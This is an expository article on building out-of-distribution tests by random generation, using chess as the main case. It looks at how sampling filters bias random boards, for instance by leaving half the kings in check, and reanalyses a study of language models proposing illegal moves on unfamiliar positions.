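# Out-of-distribution tests built by random generation: methods, structural biases and what a performance drop shows

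## How inputs far from the training data are made

Out-of-distribution testing measures how a machine-learning system performs on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers use it to find out whether a system scores well because it has learned the task, in which case it should also handle unfamiliar cases, or because it has stored many solved cases and recalls the closest one. An ordinary test cannot distinguish these explanations if its questions, or near copies of them, also appear in the training data. For large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge text collections, outsiders seldom know what the training data contain.

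The easiest way to make inputs that are unlikely to appear in the training data is to generate them at random. If a program places chess pieces randomly on a board, the resulting position is almost certainly not in any system's training data. But the position will also have pawns in odd places, exposed kings and perhaps half the pieces missing, and a system may play it badly for any of these reasons.

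### Training distribution, support and distance

The training distribution gives the probability of each input in the data a system learned from. Its support is the set of inputs whose probability is above zero. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its probability under the training distribution is zero or very low. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, use the term more broadly. They call conditions OOD whenever the test distribution differs from the training distribution, which, read literally, includes a test with the same inputs in different proportions. The stricter definition is the useful one for questions about memory.

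An input can be new without being out of distribution. Many chess games reach a position that has never been played before, but most of these positions look normal and are missing from archives of past games only because the archives are finite.

Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) give a two-dimensional example in *phepy*, a software package for comparing methods that detect OOD inputs. The training points lie in two separate clusters along a straight line, and the quantity to predict depends only on the position along the line. A point well off the line is OOD. A point on the line but between the clusters is harder to classify, because no training point lies there, yet a system that has learned the rule would still predict its value correctly. Their reference solution treats the whole line as in-distribution, but they present it as only one possible ideal.

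How far an input is from the training data depends on the distance measure, and two measures can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose two-dimensional training data are scattered around a line, with a standard deviation of 3 along the line and 0.1 across it. One input lies 3 units from the centre along the line, and another lies 0.5 units from the centre, perpendicular to the line. In Euclidean distance, the first is six times as far from the centre as the second. Mahalanobis distance divides by the standard deviation in each direction, which puts the first at distance 1 and the second at distance 5.

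Krumbiegel and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance works very well on the line but fails on their example in which the training points lie around a wavy circle with none inside. The mean of the data is at the empty center, so the distance there is zero. The Local Outlier Factor, which estimates how densely training points surround an input, works on both shapes but classifies the gap on the line as out-of-distribution.

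Chess has the same difficulty. The distance between a board and the closest known position could be measured by the number of squares on which they differ, the number of moves between them, or the difference in pieces. If one knight in a famous opening position is shifted by one square, the new board is almost identical to the old one by the first measure but may be many moves away by the second. Pleiss and colleagues used random placement, putting pieces on randomly chosen squares instead of playing moves, to get as far from familiar positions as they could. They confirmed that none of the boards occurred in a database of games, but they did not compute a distance.

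### Drawing, stepping and searching

A generator is the procedure that produces the test inputs, including its random draws and filters. Generators produce inputs far from the training data in three main ways.

The most direct method is to draw inputs at random within the rules of the domain and discard any that are already known. Examples include random placement and feeding random numbers to a system that expects measurements. The method requires only a list of things to exclude, not a model of the training data, but it does not control where the draws fall. Krumbiegel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell familiar points from random noise in a ten-dimensional space where the familiar data all shared one fixed value in one dimension. The classifier failed because nothing had kept the noise from overlapping with the familiar data.

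A generator can also start from a familiar input and change it in random steps. In chess, this means playing random legal moves from the starting position, with the number of moves controlling how far the result is from that position. A few moves leave most of the original structure intact. After ten random moves per side, most of the pieces are still on the board, and the position is one that legal play can reach. Random play also creates patterns of its own, such as pieces placed where the opponent can take them for nothing, which strong players avoid.

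The third way is to choose a quantity that stands for distance and search for inputs that make it large. Krumbiegel and colleagues tried the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which calculates how a small change in each input number would affect an error measure, then changes every number in the direction that raises the error. They first generated new familiar-looking points from an estimate of the training density, then pushed each one until a reference detector reconstructed it badly. The size of the push mattered a good deal. When sizes were drawn at random, the synthetic points lay close around the familiar region, but some fell inside it. Their remedy moves the points farther from that region whenever the detector's average confidence in familiar inputs drops below a limit such as 0.95, and closer otherwise.

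A search can also divide an existing dataset, without changing the inputs, so that the training and test parts lie as far apart as possible. Every test input is then real, but anything correlated with the maximised distance, such as length or word rarity, will also differ between the two parts.

### Check, legal moves and centipawns

Many of the best-documented cases come from chess because its rules are exact, large archives of games show which positions are familiar, and programs can grade any move.

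Under the Laws of Chess of FIDE, the international chess federation, a king is in check when at least one enemy piece attacks it. A legal move follows the movement rules for the piece and does not leave or put the mover's own king in check. A player in check must therefore move the king to safety, capture the attacker or block its line. White has 20 legal moves from the starting position, while a player in check often has only a handful. If a player has no legal move, the game is lost by checkmate if the player is in check and drawn by stalemate if not.

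Language models usually receive a chess position as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). The starting position is `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`. The text before the first space describes the board row by row from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, the remaining castling rights, the target square for an en passant pawn capture, and two move counters. To detect a check, a reader has to work out from this string which squares line up on the board.

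A chess engine is a program that plays by looking ahead through moves and replies and scoring the resulting positions. Depth is the number of half-moves it looks ahead, though modern engines skip most branches. Scores are given in centipawns, and 100 centipawns used to equal the value of one pawn. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, now scale the score so that an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning. They derived the winning chances from games that the engine played against itself, so the meaning of a centipawn is less certain for positions that no game would produce.

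Centipawn loss is how much a move worsens the player's position, as evaluated by a chess engine. If the engine evaluates White's position at +50 before White moves and −70 after, the loss is 120 centipawns. The best move has a loss of zero. The illegal-move rate is the share of positions in which a system proposes a move that the rules forbid, and it can be measured without an engine.

### A filter that moves the kings

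Most generators use rejection sampling, which draws candidates at random and discards those that fail a condition until enough have passed. Any two candidates that pass keep the relative probabilities they had before, but the filtering changes the average features of the set, including features the condition doesn't test.

The smallest chess example has only the two kings. The generator puts the white king on one of the 64 squares at random and the black king on one of the other 63, which gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 equally likely boards. The white king is on each square with probability 1/64. The rules do not allow kings on adjacent squares, so the generator discards those boards. A king in the corner has 3 neighbouring squares, a king elsewhere on the edge has 5, and a king in the interior has 8. This leaves 4 × 60 + 24 × 58 + 36 × 55 = 3,612 boards, about 90% of the total.

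| White king's square | Number of such squares | Squares left for the black king | Chance of each square before the filter | Chance after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 4 | 60 | 1.56% | 1.66% |
| Edge, not corner | 24 | 58 | 1.56% | 1.61% |
| Interior | 36 | 55 | 1.56% | 1.52% |

Although the condition concerned only the distance between the kings, a king is now 9% more likely to be on a given corner square than on a given interior one. In general, the probability of a feature after filtering is its original probability times the pass rate among candidates with that feature, divided by the overall pass rate, so features that make a candidate more likely to pass become more common.

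A distortion of nine per cent is harmless, but thirty pieces and several filters create a bigger problem. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, used the two kings to argue against a forum member's plan for sampling chess positions, which was to pick a number of pieces between 2 and 32, place them one at a time on free squares, and start again whenever the board breaks a rule. He replied that this also distorts the number of pawns, the pawn structures and the number of promotions, that the distortions compound, and that there is no good way to find out how large they are. This makes the procedure unusable for estimating a total, which was his aim, but someone who only wants test positions can at least measure the more obvious features afterwards.

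### Valid positions and reachable positions

A chess position is valid if it passes the formal checks of the rules, and reachable if some sequence of legal moves from the starting position produces it. The difference matters because software tests only validity. *Core*, in the documentation of the popular programming library python-chess, lists the library's checks: each side has exactly one king, no pawn stands on the first or last row, the side that has just moved is not in check, the checking pieces form a possible combination, and there is not too much material. According to *Core*, a board can pass all these checks without being reachable. Under the FIDE Laws of Chess, however, a position is illegal if no series of legal moves leads to it.

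*On the number of chess positions*, which Tromp posted on chess.com as johntromp, describes an early sample of 100 boards. One of them would pass a simple validity check but cannot be reached in a legal game. It has a white bishop on a1 and a white pawn on b2. The bishop could have reached a1 only through b2, but the pawn has been there since the start of the game, because pawns never move backwards.

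Of the two million draws behind Tromp's final estimate, 190,447 gave positions that passed his simple tests. For each of these, he and his helpers, mainly the programmer Peter Österlund, looked for either a game that leads to the position or a proof that none exists. Only 112,754 were reachable, so 41% of the positions that passed were impossible. This share depends on how he drew the positions and does not carry over to other generators.

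A board position that legal play cannot reach can still be a fair test, because its legal moves are as well defined as those of a reachable position and an engine can evaluate it. It is also out-of-distribution in the strictest sense, since it has zero probability of appearing in a collection of played games.

### What a random chess position looks like

In Tromp's project, "random" meant that every reachable chess position had the same chance of being drawn. He numbered the positions, because placing pieces at random can't give them equal chances. As Tromp outlines it, the program fixes one aspect of the board after another: the side to move, the size of each army, the places of the pawns, the types of the other pieces and finally their squares. It counts the options remaining at each stage, so it can turn any whole number below about 8.7 × 10^45 into a position. The numbered set contains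 every reachable position and many unreachable ones. Tromp repeatedly drew a random number, built its position and checked whether that position was reachable. A little over 5% were, which puts the number of reachable positions at about 4.8 × 10^44. Claude Shannon's 1950 figure of 10^43 is a rougher estimate. Kryukov points out in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP)* that it leaves out positions after captures and promotions.

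Chess positions drawn uniformly at random don't look like ordinary chess. In one board from the sample of 100, White has six bishops, three rooks, two queens and two pawns. Pawns that reach the far side of the board are promoted to other pieces. Boards full of promoted pieces vastly outnumber the rest because there are so many ways to choose and arrange those pieces. In the tables that johntromp posted for the numbered set, about 72% of positions have exactly 28 pieces. Once each side has lost two pawns, leaving 28 pieces, all the remaining pawns can get past each other and promote. The most common number of promotions is nine. By johntromp's count, only about one position in 450,000 needs no promoted piece.

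Those shares include unreachable boards, and ordinary chess positions are even rarer when these are excluded. Gourion (2021), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams*, proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal arrangements of pieces are possible without promotion. Even allowing for the side to move, that is at most a few in ten million of the estimated 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions.

The forum member's plan places pieces at random, with each number of pieces from 2 to 32 equally likely, so 74% of boards have 24 pieces or fewer before any filtering. In Tromp's numbered set, only 0.009% do. Both procedures are random and cover all of chess, so a researcher who reports only that the test positions were "random" leaves out most of what matters about them.

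Random chess positions still look strange without extra promoted pieces, their most obvious oddity. When a critic on the forum objected to all the promoted pieces, johntromp prepared samples without extra ones. Tromp had predicted that most would still look weird, "Just less weird". Of the first hundred, 70 were plainly illegal, and the critic picked four of the other 30 as sensible at first glance.

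### Why everything changes at once

In a large input space, familiar inputs are such a small fraction of the possible ones that a random draw almost always misses them. The archive that Pleiss and colleagues used to exclude known positions holds more than 2.7 million games by strong players. If each game contributed a hundred positions that occur in no other, the archive would cover about one reachable position in 10^36. A generator that looks up each random board and discards known ones will therefore almost never discard any.

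A random board is also unusual in many ways at once. In real games, the moves that produce a position make its features depend on each other: pawns stay on their own columns unless they capture, pieces tend to leave the board in pairs, and kings sit behind pawns. A random draw ignores all of these dependencies. Suppose a typical input has twenty independent features in their normal range, and a random draw gets each one right half the time. On average ten features will be wrong, and fewer than one draw in a million will have all twenty right. Real features are not independent, so these exact figures mean little, but the example shows why random generation almost never yields an input that is unfamiliar in one way and otherwise ordinary.

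Two properties are confounded when they change together, so that nobody can tell which one caused an effect. Structural biases, or artefacts, are systematic differences between test and familiar inputs that come from the generator rather than from unfamiliarity itself. In chess, the frequency of check is an obvious candidate. In a valid position, the side that has just moved can't be in check, but the side to move can be. Among the uniformly drawn positions that passed johntromp's legality checker, about six in ten had the side to move in check.

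A player might propose an illegal move in 5% of positions without check and 50% of positions with check, whether or not the position is familiar. On opening positions, 1% of them with check, the player's illegal-move rate would be 5.45%. On generated boards, half of them with check, it would be 27.5%. This fivefold rise would come entirely from the larger share of positions with check. A second player, unaffected by check but much worse on unfamiliar boards, could produce the same two rates. The cause of a drop in scores on generated inputs therefore can't be determined from the two averages alone.

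## Language models on randomly filled chess boards

To study how much of a language model's chess ability comes from memory, Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of 500 positions, each less likely than the one before to occur in the models' training data. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the best move in every position. All the models proposed illegal moves most often on the randomly filled boards. Even GPT-5 with reasoning enabled did so in about one in eight of those positions.

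### Well-known positions and random moves

The well-known positions come from the opening. A program searched outward from the starting position, one half-move deeper at a time, and kept every position that at least 1,000 games in the Lichess Masters database had reached. The database holds games played since 1952 by players with a FIDE rating of 2,200 or more. Pleiss and colleagues also tried a minimum of 100 games, which let in too many little-studied positions, and a minimum of 10,000, which left too few positions. They can't prove that any particular position was in a model's training data, but an opening that thousands of masters have played also appears in many books and on many websites.

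For the intermediate set, the program played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any final position that was already in the database. The remaining positions are new, but a player could still recognise many of their pawn structures. The third set consists of the randomly filled boards.

### Where the database runs out

Pleiss and colleagues used a small study to choose both the number of random moves and the number of pieces on the random boards. They simulated 50 games to see how quickly play reaches positions that are not in the masters database. At each turn, the program chose one of Stockfish's three highest-rated moves, then looked up the new position in the database. Coverage was high at first but fell quickly, and the simulated games were new after about move nine, so the researchers chose ten random moves per side.

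Coverage was lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces were left on the board. It rose again from about move 49, when some games were down to seven pieces or fewer. All positions with so few pieces appear in endgame tablebases, which are computed files that give the correct result for each position. Pleiss and colleagues still took their familiar set only from the opening, because a tablebase contains each position once, while a popular opening position occurs thousands of times.

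The positions that the database did not cover had 20.25 pieces on average, so the researchers aimed for ten pieces per side. These positions ranged from crowded ones shortly after the opening to endgames with eight pieces. The average describes how many pieces they typically had, but not the pieces' types or locations.

### How the generator fills a board

The program starts with an empty board and puts the two kings on random squares. It then adds ten pieces for each side, placing each on a random free square. Each added piece has a 4/11 (36%) chance of being a pawn, a 2/11 (18%) chance each of being a knight, a bishop or a rook, and a 1/11 (9%) chance of being a queen.

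Neither side may have more pieces of one type than it has at the start of a game: eight pawns, two knights, two bishops, two rooks and one queen. A random draw that would exceed a limit adds no piece. Suppose White's ten draws are pawn, rook, pawn, queen, knight, rook, pawn, queen, rook and bishop. The second queen and the third rook exceed their limits, so White ends up with a king and eight other pieces.

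The program then discards boards that fail python-chess's validity checks, boards on which the game has already ended, and the rare board that occurs in the masters database. It repeats this process until 500 boards have passed.

In an earlier version of their paper, titled *Trapped in the Past?*, Pleiss and colleagues described this method as uniform sampling of legal configurations. But the weights and limits determine each army's makeup, and no army has a second queen or a third rook, so the sampling is not uniform in the sense that Tromp's was. Different weights would produce different boards and quite possibly different scores.

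### How much material to expect

Without the filters, the weights and limits determine how much material each side has on average. Chess players commonly count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full army without the king is worth 39.

The chance that ten draws include no queen is (10/11)^10, or 38.6%. Because each side is limited to one queen, it gets exactly one in the other 61.4% of cases. The average number of queens is therefore 0.614, and their average contribution is 9 × 0.614 = 5.5 pawn units. For knights, the chance of none is (9/11)^10 = 13.4%, the chance of exactly one is 29.9%, and the remaining 56.7% of cases give two. The average is 0.299 + 2 × 0.567 = 1.43 knights. The average numbers of bishops and rooks are the same.

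| Piece | Chance per draw | Limit | Average number | Value of one | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 36.4% | 8 | 3.64 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Knight | 18.2% | 2 | 1.43 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Bishop | 18.2% | 2 | 1.43 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Rook | 18.2% | 2 | 1.43 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Queen | 9.1% | 1 | 0.61 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Total | | | 8.55 | | 24.9 |

Without the limits, ten draws would be worth 31.8 pawn units. The limits lower this by almost seven units, mostly by removing surplus queens and rooks. They also leave each side with about 9.5 pieces including the king, or 19 on the whole board, which is close to the 20 suggested in the coverage study.

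Pleiss and colleagues report an average of 24.36 pawn units for White and 24.99 for Black, with standard deviations of 4.69 and 4.74. The calculation gives an average of 24.92 for each side and a standard deviation of about 4.7. The calculation therefore describes the generator well, and the filters can't have changed the total amount of material much.

White's average is 0.63 lower than Black's, though the program uses the same random procedure for both sides. With 500 boards, a gap of this size would arise by chance about once in thirty samples, so it may be due to chance. The rule that the side not to move may not be in check could also cause it. If White is to move, the program discards every board on which a white piece attacks the black king. A strong white army attacks more squares than a weak one, so the program discards more of its boards, and White is weaker on average in those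 that remain. The rule doesn't restrict Black's pieces in the same way, because they may attack the white king.

The effect could easily be large enough. If having a white queen made a board one fifth less likely to pass, the share of boards with a white queen would fall from 61% to 56%, and this alone would reduce White's average material by about half a pawn. A smaller effect works in the other direction, because python-chess's *Source code for chess* flags boards with too many checking pieces, which would remove some boards where Black is strong.

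This explanation is conjecture, and it holds only if White is to move on all or most of the boards. By default, the library gives White the move on a cleared board, and White is to move in the random board that Pleiss and colleagues print as an example. If the program chose the side to move at random, the rule would weaken White and Black equally, and chance would be the better explanation.

### The scores

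Each model received a position in FEN and a request for the best move, with a justification of at most three sentences. The models were told in the prompt that an illegal move counted as a failed attempt and that they could not use web searches or other tools. They got no list of legal moves, no record of earlier moves and no second try.

Stockfish graded the answers. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the same as being checkmated. The models had to give every move in both standard algebraic notation, in which a knight move might be Nf3, and UCI notation, which names the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, as in g1f3. The main analysis uses the algebraic answers. The figures below come from the UCI answers, which Pleiss and colleagues used to check that the results did not depend on the notation. "Minimal" and "moderate" describe how much GPT-5 reasons before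 it answers.

| Model | Illegal moves, well-known positions | Illegal moves, after random moves | Illegal moves, random boards | Average loss, well-known positions | Average loss, after random moves | Average loss, random boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
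| GPT-5 (moderate) | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, with more illegal moves as the positions became less familiar.

Average centipawn loss and the illegal-move rate overlap a lot. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 838 centipawns on the random boards, but 650 of those came from the penalty for illegal moves, which it played in 65% of positions. Its legal moves were also far worse on random boards, losing an average of 537 centipawns, compared with 26 on well-known positions and 292 after random moves. Comparing these legal-move averages between models requires care, because each average covers only the positions where that model moved legally. If a model plays illegal moves on the hardest boards, those boards are left out of its average.

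Newer GPT models improved most on familiar positions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 91% on well-known positions, 51% after random moves and 15% on random boards. On the random boards, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was barely better than GPT-4o. The illegal-move rate fell from 67.6% to 65.0%, and the average loss of legal moves stayed at about 535 centipawns. In *Trapped in the Past?*, Pleiss and colleagues projected from these slowing gains that within two generations, each new model would reduce the loss on unfamiliar positions by only one or two per cent, though they warned that two steps between generations are little evidence for a trend.

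### What reasoning bought

GPT-5's results with moderate reasoning undermine that projection. It's the same generation of model, and more reasoning cut its illegal-move rate on random boards from 65% to 12.4%. It made 62 illegal moves on the random boards but none in 500 attempts on each of the other two sets, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The model reasoned at much greater length when a position was unfamiliar. To choose one move, it used an average of about 3,400 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in a well-known position, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 on a random board. The researchers equate 17,000 tokens to about 50 pages of text.

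Pleiss and colleagues argue that reasoning helps less as positions become less familiar. They divided the reduction in loss by the loss that remained, then by the number of tokens. By this measure, the improvement per token was 50% lower on positions reached by random moves than on well-known positions, and 89% lower on random boards. They took this as a sign that reasoning mainly helps a model find the right memory.

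Their conclusion depends on measuring improvement in proportions. The result reverses when improvement is measured in centipawns. A thousand tokens of reasoning removed about 13 centipawns of loss on well-known positions, 31 after random moves and 33 on random boards. GPT-5 had little left to gain on well-known positions, where it lost only 56 centipawns even with minimal reasoning, and much more to gain on the others. Neither measure is obviously right, but a result that reverses with the unit is weak evidence about how reasoning works.

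### The case for memory

Pleiss and colleagues rest their argument mainly on the illegal moves. They concede that the rise in centipawn loss could partly reflect how hard it is for anyone to find a good move on a strange board. But the rules are the same on every board, and checking whether a move is legal takes a limited number of steps and no judgement. A player who knows the rules may need longer on an odd position but should not start breaking them. If a system plays legally in the opening and illegally on a random board, the natural conclusion is that it had learned which moves usually follow which positions, and not the rules that make those moves legal.

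The extreme strangeness of random boards can't be the whole explanation for the drop in performance, because the drop appears well before the boards become extremely strange. Positions reached by ten random moves are not especially weird, and few of them have a king in check, yet GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had an illegal-move rate seven times as high on them as on well-known positions. Notation doesn't explain the drop either, since the pattern is the same in both notations. If some random boards had been in the training data, the models should have done better on them, so the true effect of unfamiliarity would be larger than the measured one.

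The performance drop may also come from how language models read text. A model breaks a line of FEN into tokens, and frequent strings tend to become single tokens. The line for a famous opening may therefore split into familiar chunks, while the line for a random board may split into small, rare pieces. In that case the model would fail to read the board correctly before it applied any rules. Pleiss and colleagues reply that this would still be a dependence on familiar patterns, because a system with a firm grasp of the rules could work through the line character by character. That is a fair point about whether the models are reliable, but it is weaker evidence that they never learned the rules, since someone who knows the rules can still misapply them after misreading the board. The researchers suggest giving models the board in a different format to measure how much of the drop comes from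 reading.

The argument is weakest where it combines the intermediate set with the runs with reasoning. The intermediate set provides positions that are unfamiliar but not bizarre, and the runs with reasoning show that illegal moves persist even when the model has plenty of time to check. But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in the intermediate set. It made them only on the random boards, which differ from ordinary positions in material and many other ways, so the strangeness of those boards might explain why illegal moves increased despite the reasoning. Centipawn loss did rise in the intermediate set, from 9 to 70, but the researchers consider this measure less conclusive.

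The later version of the paper is more cautious than *Trapped in the Past?*, in which Pleiss and colleagues framed their results in terms of "fluid" and "crystallized" intelligence, psychologists' names for working out new problems and for drawing on acquired knowledge. They wrote then that the models' strategic reasoning collapsed to zero without memorised patterns, because the legal moves the models chose on random boards were no better than random ones. In the later version, they claim a robust association between how familiar a position probably is and how well the models play it, but say they have not isolated the causal effect of familiarity. They argue that this would require changing the training data while keeping the test positions the same, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model.

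Outsiders can know what a model was trained on if they train a small one themselves. Tang (2026) did this in *Generalization or Memorization?* with KinGPT, a chess model with 25 million parameters, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also uses a chess model with known training data. Tang trained one copy of KinGPT on positions from chess puzzles, another on positions from games that Stockfish played against weakened versions of itself, and a third on both. Tang then tested the copies on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles, none of which were in the puzzle training data. The copy trained on puzzles gave a legal move 98.5% of the time, the copy trained on games 28.3%, and the copy trained on both 99.5%.

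Tang concludes that the kinds of positions in the training data largely determine whether such a model plays legally, as the memory explanation predicts. All the copies were tested on the same positions, so the difficulty of those positions can't explain the difference between the copies. But the amount of training differed too. The puzzle collection had 13.3 million positions and the game collection fewer than 55,000, and the first copy also trained on twenty times as much text. A model that has seen 244 times as many positions might well learn the rules better whatever the positions are. Using two collections of equal size would have settled whether the kind of position mattered.

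### Reasoning settings and newer models

Most of the runs by Pleiss and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings. This makes the models easier to compare with older ones that don't reason before answering, but it doesn't show how well the models can play. The setting makes a large difference in chess. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had 44 language models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The 15 models specially trained to reason won 45.4% of their games on average, while the other 29 won 0.7%. Those 29 lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly trying illegal moves.

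In *LLM Chess*, language models played against an opponent that moves at random. Such an opponent leads to unfamiliar positions within a few moves, much as the generator behind the intermediate set does. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 of its games by checkmate. The models could ask for a list of legal moves, so these wins are weak evidence that o3 knows the rules. But they show that a language model can play purposefully in positions that no database contains, at least against a very weak opponent.

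Newer models have since played a lot of chess, but mostly under conditions that differ from those of Pleiss and colleagues in some important way. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models current in February 2026 play full games against each other at their default settings. The models received the position in FEN and all previous moves, but no list of legal moves, and had three more tries after an illegal move. Gemini 3 Flash came second with a rating of 1297, just behind Gemini 3 Pro and far ahead of GPT-5.2 at 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 236. These ratings compare the models only with each other. The researchers say that the complexity of such games rules out rote memorisation, but all the positions come from games between competent or semi-competent players, so none looks like a randomly filled board.

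Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a new version of its chess puzzle benchmark in October 2026 and re-ran every model it could. In each puzzle, the model has to find a strong move in a given position. This is closer to the task Pleiss and colleagues set, but the benchmark does not vary how familiar the positions are.

The test most similar to the random boards, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), measures whether language models notice that a position is impossible. A program placed the pieces according to six patterns, such as two white kings or a pawn on the first row, and filled in the rest of the FEN line at random. All 500 boards were invalid, and a model passed if it declined to evaluate the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once named the violation but still gave a numerical evaluation, which counted as a failure. Pleiss and colleagues instead measured whether models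 can move correctly in a valid position.

Nobody appears to have published a later test on valid, randomly filled boards. GPT-5's illegal-move rate fell from 65% to 12.4% with moderate reasoning, which suggests that current models, several generations newer, would do considerably better at high reasoning settings. A test on 500 boards would take an afternoon of computing and could show whether their rate reaches zero on such boards, as GPT-5's did after ten random moves per side.

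## What random placement changed besides familiarity

The random boards differ from the other two sets in features anyone can count without running a language model. Pleiss and colleagues publish the main counts in the later version of their paper.

| Average per position (± standard deviation) | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side to move in check | 0.4% (2 positions) | 3.4% (17) | 54.0% (270) |
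| Legal moves | 26.27 ± 4.42 | 31.21 ± 7.68 | 19.75 ± 18.85 |
| White's material, in pawns | 38.98 ± 0.13 | 37.76 ± 2.20 | 24.36 ± 4.69 |
| Black's material, in pawns | 38.99 ± 0.11 | 37.84 ± 2.30 | 24.99 ± 4.74 |

The share of positions with the side to move in check matters most, because the researchers base their argument on illegal moves, which the models propose far more often when in check. On random boards, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning proposed an illegal move 21.9% of the time when in check and 0.9% of the time otherwise.

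### Why half the kings are in check

In a game, a player in check has to end the check immediately, so a position taken from a game seldom has a king in check. A random board has no previous moves, so a king is in check whenever an enemy piece happens to be placed where it attacks the king.

The number of squares each piece attacks gives a good estimate of how often that happens. Koetke (1977), in *Creative Chess*, calculated the chance that a piece gives check if it and the enemy king stand on random squares of an otherwise empty board. A rook attacks 14 of the other 63 squares wherever it stands, so its chance is 14/63, or 2/9. The chance is 13/36 for a queen, 5/36 for a bishop and 1/12 for a knight. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, gives matching averages for the number of squares attacked, which are 22.75 for a queen, 8.75 for a bishop and 5.25 for a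 knight.

On a fuller board, other pieces block some of these lines. *A Better Way to Calculate Mobility* gives averages of 7.88 reachable squares for a rook and 5.81 for a bishop when about 20 pieces are on the board. A queen moves like both, so it reaches 13.69. Knights jump over other pieces, so they lose no squares. A pawn attacks two squares, or one if it stands on an edge file, for an average of 1.75. The expected number of checks from each type of piece is the chance that one such piece gives check, multiplied by the average number of them in an army, which was calculated earlier from the generator's weights.

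| Piece | Average number per side | Squares attacked | Chance that one gives check | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 0.61 | 13.69 | 21.7% | 0.13 |
| Rook | 1.43 | 7.88 | 12.5% | 0.18 |
| Bishop | 1.43 | 5.81 | 9.2% | 0.13 |
| Knight | 1.43 | 5.25 | 8.3% | 0.12 |
| Pawn | 3.64 | 1.75 | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Total | 8.55 | | | 0.66 |

Two pieces sometimes attack the king at once, so 0.66 checks per board means that about half the kings are in check. The counted share is 54.0%.

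Before any filtering, this estimate applies to both kings. The validity test in python-chess then discards every board on which the side that has just moved is in check, but keeps boards on which the side to move is in check. Discarding those boards too would have removed this bias, but the program would have had to draw about twice as many boards.

A generator's author can easily misjudge how often a feature occurs. For one of the patterns in *Beyond Accuracy*, a program put two kings and two rooks on random squares and labelled the boards as having both kings in check, but the side not to move was in check on only 25 of the 81 boards.

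### Very few legal moves or very many

On random boards, the number of legal moves has a standard deviation of 18.85 in the table, almost as large as the average of 19.75. Since every board has at least one legal move, a spread this large means the counts can't cluster around the average. They probably fall into two groups, boards with check and boards without. If the 54% of boards with check had 4 legal moves on average, the other 46% would need about 38 to bring the overall average to 19.75. That gap alone would produce a standard deviation of 17, close to the actual value.

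Few random boards have close to the average number of legal moves, and the average is misleading for boards without check. It is lower for random boards than for opening positions, but random boards without check probably allow many more moves than opening positions do. In the opening, rooks, bishops and queens stand behind their own pawns, while random placement scatters them over a half-empty board, where they have more room to move. A pawn that can promote also adds four moves for each square it can reach, one for each piece it could become.

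Material is low because the program makes only ten draws per side and discards surplus pieces. This could make the task easier or harder for a language model, since there are fewer pieces to track but more open lines to follow. A bigger problem is that none of the three sets contains ordinary positions from later in a game, with about 24 pawns' worth of material per side. The well-known positions all come from the opening, with nearly every piece on the board, and the positions after random moves have lost only about one pawn's worth per side. If a model plays worse whenever many pieces have left the board, its drop in performance would therefore look like an effect of unfamiliar boards.

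### Giving both sets the same share of checks

Standardisation recomputes an average as if two test sets had the same share of some feature. Here it keeps the illegal-move rates measured on random boards with and without check, but weights them by the shares in the set reached by random moves, where 3.4% of positions have a check. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the actual and standardised rates are:

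0.54 × 21.9% + 0.46 × 0.9% = 12.2%

0.034 × 21.9% + 0.966 × 0.9% = 1.6%

| Model | Illegal moves in check | Illegal moves without check | All random boards | With 3.4% in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.3% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 (moderate) | 21.9% | 0.9% | 12.2% | 1.6% |

These rates come from the models' answers in algebraic notation, so the totals differ slightly from the UCI figures given earlier.

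Adjusting for the surplus checks removes almost nine tenths of GPT-5's illegal moves on random boards. This standardisation changes little for GPT-3.5, because the model fails on nearly every random board, with or without a check.

Pleiss and colleagues report that boards with check account for between 57% (GPT-3.5) and 97% (GPT-5 with moderate reasoning) of a model's illegal moves on the random boards. Since 54% of the random boards have a check, GPT-3.5's share is only slightly above the 54% expected from a model that check didn't affect.

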